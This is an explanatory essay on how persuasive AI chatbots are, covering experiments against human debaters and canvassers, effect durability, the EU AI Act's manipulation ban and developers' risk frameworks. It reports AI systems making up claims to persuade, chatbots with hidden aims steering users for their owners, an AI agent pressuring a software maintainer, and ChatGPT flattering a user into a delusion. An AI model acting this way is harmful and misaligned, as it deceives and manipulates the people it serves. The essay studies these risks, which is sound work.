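Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, so a chatbot with enough accurate material gains nothing by lying. But a weak case may not have 37 accurate claims in its favour, and readers don't seem to be any less persuaded when a chatbot makes up the rest.

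These experiments don't prove that the claims themselves changed people's minds. The researchers did not randomly vary the number of claims while holding everything else constant, and a persuader who makes more claims may also be clearer or more confident. The slowed-down AI is the best evidence that volume matters, because the researchers controlled how much it could write. Participants rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less, and those ratings fell more than their ratings of how enjoyable the conversation was. But even if volume is the cause, the experiments don't show whether people weigh 37 separate reasons, wait for one that appeals to them, or assume that anyone with so much to say must have a good case.

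In 71 percent of their conversations, the human persuaders said they had relied more on stories, shared values or careful listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the factual ones.

### Asking for money

Agreeing with a proposal costs nothing, so the fourth experiment asked people for money. The researchers recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Each participant talked by text with a canvasser or with Claude Opus 4.6, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. The researchers told the AI to explain what donations achieve.

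People who talked with the AI gave 21.3 pence more than the control group, and people who talked with a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more. The AI was therefore about three times as effective, but that ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The AI persuaded somewhat more people to give, and those who did gave larger amounts.

Linch objects that the researchers overstate this result, since giving away part of a pound may have little to do with how people decide on a real donation. Participants had also only just received the money. Canvassers usually work face to face, where it is harder to end the conversation and a friendly manner probably matters more than on a screen. The experiment does show that the AI influenced what people did with the money as well as how they answered a questionnaire.

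### Influence and judgement

In all these experiments the researchers chose the opinion in advance and participants moved towards it on average, so AI persuasion can produce a specified average result. It also works on a wider range of people than hypnosis does. The AI was more persuasive than the human persuaders on all ten policies and in 45 of the 49 groups of participants that Hackenburg and colleagues examined, divided by characteristics such as age, politics and personality. But it is far from working on nearly everyone. Among people who at first opposed a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent for the different groups of human persuaders. Some of those who changed sides may have started just short of the midpoint of the scale.

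It is harder to say whether the AI gets around people's judgement. It gave them reasons, as ordinary persuasion does, but someone facing 37 claims in 15 minutes can't check many of them, and when some are false, the person unknowingly decides based on bad information. That is closer to being deceived than to being controlled, because someone who looked the claims up could still change their mind.

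*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) studied chatbots with secret aims. In the experiment, 1,035 people in Britain and the United States asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, for example about loneliness or whether to start investing. Some of the chatbots had a secret aim that served their owner, such as making the person more dependent on AI or selling them a paid app. Others had one meant to help the person. Participants rated a related belief before and after the conversation.

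The researchers then tried four existing methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasive tactics in text. The scores did not correlate with how much people's beliefs had changed, so a company that screened its chatbot for manipulative language could miss the conversations that influence people most. However, the comparison had a weakness. It ignored the direction of the change, so someone who moved away from the chatbot's position counted the same as someone who moved toward it.

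Shen and colleagues also describe a 2025 experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which chatbots with hidden aims moved people towards harmful choices about money and personal problems. Giving the chatbots explicit psychological tactics added little to the effect of the hidden aims alone. Like the clients of a dishonest financial adviser, the participants had asked for advice and had no reason to think that the chatbot was working for somebody else.

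### Ten months later

Most persuasion experiments measure people's opinions immediately afterwards, when the arguments are fresh. In their 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed some participants again after a month and found that 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

In September 2026 the researchers invited everyone who had been a target of persuasion in the contest with the debaters to take a follow-up survey. Of those who had discussed policies, 2,782 rated the policies again five to ten months after their conversation, most of them after about ten months. The table shows the average effect on these people, in points.

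| Persuader | Straight afterwards | At the follow-up | Plausible range at the follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Humans | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 |

About a seventh of the AI's effect remained. The humans' effect was too small to detect, and the AI's lead had fallen to 1.5 points. In the donation experiment, participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, and those who had talked with the AI did not give detectably more.

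The follow-up was not part of the preregistered plan, so it deserves a little more caution than the original results. But the AI and human persuaders lost similar shares of their participants, and the result held up when the researchers adjusted for the dropouts.

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that an effect lasting for months can't be explained by participants telling researchers what they wanted to hear. That is a fair argument about the 1.9 points that lasted, but it applies less to the other 11. Some of those may have come from politeness towards a chatbot that had just spent 14 minutes trying to persuade the participants, and some from real changes of mind that wore off as people forgot the arguments or heard other ones.

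This is a poor result for anyone hoping to plant a belief. The reduction in conspiracy beliefs lasted better, at least for two months. A conspiracy theory may depend on a few specific claims, and someone who has seen them answered well may find the theory hard to believe again, whereas people keep hearing both sides of arguments about tax or immigration.

A campaign can talk to people the week before a vote rather than ten months before it, or keep talking to them. Nobody in these experiments faced the same argument from the same chatbot day after day, so we can't tell from the results whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up.

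### Outside the laboratory

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) argues that a chatbot's skill matters little to someone who never replies to it, and that the hard part of persuasion is getting people to listen, which participants in an experiment have already agreed to do. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter with AI would cost $48 to $75, compared with about $100 by traditional methods. A chatbot's messages cost almost nothing, but the saving is modest because the estimate includes the cost of reaching people, which AI has not made much cheaper.

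Tadepalli looked for signs of AI persuasion in the American midterm elections of November 2026 and found hardly any. A few campaigns used chatbots to exchange text messages with voters, which is close to what the experiments tested. One campaign reported that 1.7 percent of the voters it contacted replied, or 170 of every 10,000. If the chatbot moved each of those 170 by 12.9 points, as in the laboratory, the average opinion among all 10,000 would shift by about 0.2 points, before any of the effect wore off.

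Tadepalli's other evidence from the election is weaker. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90 percent of that and did badly, and polls had underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. But AI-generated advertisements are still advertisements, which usually have a small effect, and that effect would be undetectable given a four-point polling error. Elections also have no control group, so the Republicans might have done even worse without the advertisements.

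Foreign propagandists have had little success with AI either. OpenAI's first report on covert campaigns that used its models, published in 2024, described five. None scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Some used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. This is good evidence about the campaigns OpenAI caught, but a more successful one might look like ordinary people agreeing with each other and could be much harder to find.

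Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. According to Linch, the accounts changed people's minds more often than about 98 percent of the forum's human users did. The accounts' false identities included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The researchers dropped the study after a public outcry.

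Linch thinks the lying makes the experiment more realistic, since anyone using AI for serious harm would also lie. But the lying also makes it harder to tell why the persuasion worked, because people may give way to a supposed rape victim out of sympathy or reluctance to argue. The people on this forum had also asked to have their minds changed, so they had already got past the obstacle that Simon and Tadepalli consider the biggest.

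AI systems can also pressure people while doing other work. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, had pressured a software maintainer, who didn't give in. This single case can't show how often other people would give in.

Linch guesses that current AI is somewhere between an average person and an average professional at persuasion. This doesn't contradict the experiments with the debaters, because he defines persuasion more broadly. His definition includes building relationships, holding the public's attention and deceiving people, and nobody has tested AI against professionals at most of those. He also gives more weight to his overall impression of the world than to the experiments, which is reasonable for a guess but hard for anyone else to check. UK AISI, whose researchers ran many of the experiments, also describes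 the real-world impact as uncertain.

The argument about attention does not hold for chatbots, because hundreds of millions of people already start conversations with them every week, many to ask for advice. Whoever controls a chatbot does not have to find an audience. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an essay on AI systems whose aims conflict with those of their users, describes a hypothetical person who has relied on an AI adviser for a long time and found it nearly always right. When the AI lies, the lie looks like all its other advice, and any other sources the person checks may have got the claim from the same AI.

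This kind of influence would come from trust, as a doctor's does, rather than from winning an argument with a stranger, which is what nearly all the experiments measured. The essay describes a possible future system with no safeguards, and offers an argument rather than data. Testing that argument would mean following chatbot users for months, with some of the chatbots secretly favouring a particular view on one subject. To keep the study ethical, researchers would have to pick a subject where being misled does no harm, and the results might not apply to subjects where it does.

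## Mind-control ideas in AI law and risk assessment, 2021 to 2026

In April 2021 the European Commission proposed a ban on AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness". By then psychologists had been testing subliminal messages for decades and had found, at best, small effects on people who were already thirsty or tired. Legislators made the ban much broader before passing it, and it is now law in the European Union.

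European legislators had already barred television advertisers from using subliminal techniques in 1989, and Article 9 of the Audiovisual Media Services Directive now contains the same rule. *Prohibited AI practices* (Radel-Cormann, 2025) describes how the Commission connects this rule with the one on AI. An advertiser who hides a message in a commercial breaks the broadcasting rule whether or not the message affects anyone.

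The 2021 draft on AI was narrower, applying only if someone used the technique in order to distort a person's behaviour in a way likely to cause physical or psychological harm. The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius criticized the draft that year and repeated an example the Commission had given in briefings, in which a company plays an inaudible sound in lorry cabs to keep drivers working for longer than is safe, and uses AI to find the most effective frequency. They thought this bordered on the fantastical, and nobody has shown that such a frequency exists.

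The draft also did not cover more likely dangers, such as a chatbot that lies to someone, because the person can see the chatbot's messages. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, amendments from the European Parliament added "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", harm to groups and financial harm to the ban. The final text also covers systems that distort behaviour without anyone intending it. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025.

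### What the ban requires

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act applies only when four conditions hold together. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) set them out roughly like this:

1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
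3. The techniques are meant to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide something they otherwise would not have.
4. The distorted behaviour causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban also requires a plausible causal link between the technique, the behaviour and the harm. A company that breaks it can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means.

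Many of the Commission's examples involve no hidden message. A well-being chatbot pushes people to exercise without rest or water until one of them has a heart attack. A companion app uses emotional cues to make people dependent on it. Another chatbot imitates a relative's voice to commit fraud. The Commission adds that a system can learn to manipulate people without anyone intending it, for instance because its training rewarded answers that users liked.

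The Commission's examples of subliminal techniques are less convincing. They include images flashed too briefly to notice, words masked by other sounds and pictures hidden inside other pictures, much like the methods of Vicary, the self-help tapes and Key's advertisements. The Commission treats these as capable of influencing people but does not discuss how weak the measured effects are. It also lists stimuli that the senses cannot detect under normal conditions, which would give the brain nothing to process. The guidelines also warn of "dream-hacking and brain spyware".

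The Commission assumes that subliminal techniques could also do good. It would allow a chatbot to use them to help people quit smoking, because this does no significant harm, and a language course to use them with the learner's informed consent. The double-blind tests of self-help tapes give little reason to expect that either would work.

Because of the harm condition, stronger evidence that hidden messages do nothing narrows what this part of the AI Act covers. Suppose a shopping app flashes "buy now" for ten milliseconds and this does not change what anyone buys. The app is then not reasonably likely to cause significant harm, so the ban probably does not apply, even though the company tried to influence its customers secretly. The same flash would be illegal in a television commercial.

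### Narrow and broad definitions

The Act does not define "subliminal techniques". In 2023 Juan Pablo Bermúdez, Rune Nyrup and colleagues compared two definitions of the phrase. The narrow one covers only techniques that rely on a stimulus people cannot consciously perceive. A court could test this by checking whether people can detect the stimulus, but the definition leaves out nearly everything companies do with AI.

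Bermúdez and colleagues preferred a broader definition, which covers attempts to influence a person who is likely to remain unaware of the attempt, of how it works, or of its effects on their decisions, values and beliefs. A video app that learns which clips keep a teenager watching might qualify, even though the teenager sees every clip.

The European Commission's guidelines use very similar wording, although most of their examples fit the narrow definition. The broad definition is a problem because people seldom know exactly how anything influences them. Few shoppers know why a supermarket keeps the milk at the back, and few listeners could explain why a speech moved them. The Future of Privacy Forum objects that asking whether a technique affects how people form their values and opinions seems highly subjective. Under the broad definition, the law has to rely mainly on the harm condition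 to separate illegal manipulation from ordinary advertising.

There is still a good case for keeping the ban, which hardly burdens honest businesses because they do not need hidden messages. Most experiments have tested only a few flashes in a laboratory. An AI system could adjust what it shows one person for months, or read brain signals through a headset, and nobody knows what effect that would have. People may also reasonably object to secret attempts to influence them, even unsuccessful ones, though this argument supports the broadcasting rule better than a law that applies only when harm is involved.

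The wording on deception will probably matter more in practice than the wording on subliminal techniques, but it leaves a gap in politics. A chatbot that changes someone's vote with false claims may well be deceptive, yet the main harms the Commission lists are physical, psychological, financial and economic. It mentions harm to society mostly as something that can accompany these. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that using personal profiles for political targeting could affect citizens significantly without causing "significant harm".

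### How developers treat persuasion

In December 2023 OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, the procedure it uses to track dangerous capabilities in its models. Persuasion was one of its four risk categories, along with cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and models acting autonomously. A model would reach the highest level, "critical", if it could convince "almost anyone to take action on a belief" that went against their natural interest. This definition, which Zvi quotes in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, is very close to the claim that words can program the mind, and lacks only a requirement for how long the effect must last.

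OpenAI dropped persuasion as a tracked category in April 2025, arguing that it did not fit its framework's definition of severe harm. The updated *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would handle persuasion through limits on political uses, investigations of misuse, and its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave.

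Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, replied that society may need its own response to persuasive AI, but that this doesn't excuse OpenAI from dealing with it. A critic quoted by Fortune (2025) called the decision a mistake and wondered whether OpenAI was just chasing revenue. A safety researcher told the magazine anonymously that it was reasonable, because persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and much vaguer than the risk that a model will help someone make a weapon. He was right that a chatbot's influence over months of use is hard to evaluate before release, but the effect of a single conversation is easier to measure, as the experiments with debaters and canvassers show.

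The subject has since returned under the name "harmful manipulation". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes risk tiers for it, alongside tiers for cyber offence, weapons and loss of control. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, calls for developers of the most advanced models to assess the same four risks. Developers can sign the code voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs, and emphasises long exchanges and influence that people cannot reasonably detect.

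Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September. Its threshold covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, making severe harm more likely. This is more useful than OpenAI's old "critical" level, which required a model to be able to convince "almost anyone". A model that badly misled one person in fifty would not meet that standard, but it could do enormous damage if enough people used it. However, applying DeepMind's threshold requires estimating the damage outside the laboratory, and no test does that well yet.

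In August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework amid concern about its models' hacking abilities, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. On 29 October, it reorganized the Model Spec around five values, including human agency, which includes helping users make their own decisions. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI admitted its models do not yet fully follow the new text.

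### Who was persuaded 98.8 percent of the time

In February 2026, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, reported "successful persuasion" rates of up to 98.8 percent when AI models tried to persuade another AI model. These rates don't show how well AI can persuade people.

One model, the influencer, tried to reverse the opinion of a second model, the voter. The voter rated its agreement with a statement from 1 to 10 before and after the conversation, and any movement in the intended direction counted as a success. A voter that moved from 1 to 2 therefore counted as "persuaded", though its rating still indicated firm opposition. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both had success rates of 98.8 percent.

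The first edition of the report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), had also tested models on 8,913 people. The topics included nuclear power, self-driving cars and the genetic engineering of unborn babies. The table compares how often some of the models succeeded with people and with an AI voter, OpenAI's o4-mini.

| Influencer | Success with people | Success with the AI voter |
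|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 63.1% | 93.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.4% | 85.6% |
| o4-mini | 54.3% | 54.7% |
| GPT-4o | 43.5% | 89.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-72b | 41.1% | 49.1% |

The AI voter was easier to persuade than people, and its responses did not reliably predict which models would persuade people. GPT-4o had the second-highest success rate with the AI voter but the second-lowest with people.

Even the rates for people are hard to interpret, because the researchers did not compare them with rates after a neutral conversation. People often rate the same statement slightly differently the second time. The influencer always argued against the person's first opinion, so anyone who started at 1 or 10 could only keep that rating or move in the direction that counted as success. About 41 percent of people who talked to Qwen moved in the intended direction, while about 28 percent moved in the other.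 For Claude Sonnet 4 the figures were about 63 and 15 percent, which suggests a real effect but does not establish its size.

The 2025 edition suggested treating a success rate above 60 percent as an early warning. People moving a single point on a ten-point scale can trigger this warning, whereas OpenAI's old "critical" level would have applied only to something close to mind control.

Liu and colleagues attribute the models' weakness to training that rewards them for pleasing users. They trained two small models to resist, using examples based on how people had held on to their opinions, and this cut the average opinion shift by about half in one model and three-fifths in the other. The 98.8 percent figure therefore largely reflects how agreeable the voter was, and does not measure how often AI can control a person. That agreeableness matters if AI agents negotiate or make purchases for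 people, because one agent could talk another into a bad deal.

### Two opposite mistakes

The searches described earlier found nothing like a phrase that overrides people's decisions. Some people expect a sufficiently capable AI to find one, because computers have found inputs that break image classifiers and chatbots. A more intelligent system can search better, but there may be no such phrase to find. Looking for strange phrases could also distract a company from the polite, fluent and mostly accurate text that has changed people's minds in experiments.

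Persuasive AI can be harmful even though nobody has found a phrase that controls people's minds. A swindler who fools only one person in a thousand can still make a lot of money. Most earlier persuaders had to pay people to hold conversations or broadcast one message to everybody. A chatbot can hold millions of separate conversations at once, so a weak effect on each person, or a strong one on a few, can add up to a lot of harm.

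AI can influence people in several ways without a secret phrase. One is the amount it says, which seems to explain most of the AI's lead over expert debaters. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that AI persuasion could give power to the companies that supply the models, even if every campaign had equal access, because those companies decide which positions a model will argue for. They also think cheap persuasion could help small charities compete with rich ones, and could leave people better informed when the claims are accurate.

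Deception is another way to influence people. In 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup transferred about $25 million to criminals after a video call with what looked and sounded like his colleagues. He had been suspicious of the first message, but he judged the request to be real because the fake video call reassured him.

A chatbot can also gain influence because a person comes to rely on it. In 2025 researchers from MIT and OpenAI reported a four-week experiment in which 981 people used ChatGPT every day. Those who used it most tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. But participants chose how long to talk, so lonely people may have chosen to talk more.

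Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act separately bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. This ban does not cover loneliness, though the European Commission says Article 5(1)(a) may cover it.

### Delusions after long conversations with chatbots

In 2023, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard warned that chatbots might fuel delusions in people prone to psychosis. In 2025, the press began to report cases of people who developed delusions during weeks of conversation with a chatbot.

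Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter with no history of mental illness, spent about 300 hours over three weeks talking to ChatGPT. The conversation began with a question about pi. He came to believe that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the internet. The New York Times read the transcript and found that he had asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and that ChatGPT had reassured him each time. He began to give up the belief after describing it to another chatbot, Google's Gemini, which told him it was almost certainly false.

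This is very different from programming a mind. Nobody at OpenAI wanted Brooks to believe in a new mathematics. The belief came from his own questions and the chatbot's flattery, and a different chatbot probably would not have produced it in someone else. But the belief took over his life for three weeks, and he kept checking whether it was true.

Cases like this cannot show how often chatbots cause delusions. Researchers at King's College London collected more than a dozen in 2025, mostly from news reports, and journalists favour dramatic stories. Psychotic delusions have long involved new technologies, including radio and television. Someone who is becoming ill may also talk to a chatbot for hours because of the illness.

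In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07 percent of its users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people. About one person in 300 has schizophrenia, so one would expect many people with psychosis among that many users even if chatbots had no effect. Danish researchers searched the records of more than 50,000 psychiatric patients and found a few dozen whose use of chatbots seemed to have harmed them, including some whose delusions got worse. Doctors do not routinely ask about chatbots, so there could be many other cases that were never recorded.

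The evidence so far makes it plausible that an agreeable chatbot can strengthen a delusion, especially in someone already vulnerable. How often a chatbot starts a delusion in a healthy person is much less clear. Researchers could learn more by checking whether such cases become rarer after a company makes its chatbot less flattering, since an update reaches millions of users at once and users don't choose its timing.

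### From one conversation to a whole population

For ordinary political persuasion, a rough calculation shows how much reach matters:

average shift = share of people reached × effect on each of them × share of the effect that lasts

In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, conversations with AI moved people's opinions by 13.9 points on a 100-point scale. If a campaign had such conversations with 5 percent of a population and nobody else changed their mind, the average opinion would move by about 0.7 points. If one-seventh of that lasted ten months, as it did in the experiments, about 0.1 points would remain, which is too little for opinion polls to detect. An opposing campaign with its own chatbot could also cancel part of the shift.

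Reaching 5 percent of people is difficult. In a country with 50 million adults, it means 2.5 million conversations. The midterm campaign's chatbot got replies from 1.7 percent of the voters it texted. At that rate, texting every adult in the country would produce only 850,000 replies.

A popular AI assistant already has a large audience. If it argued for the same position with half of all adults, the same calculation gives a shift of about 7 points immediately afterwards and 1 point ten months later. This assumes that people would respond like paid volunteers in an experiment and would keep trusting an assistant that had started to lobby them.
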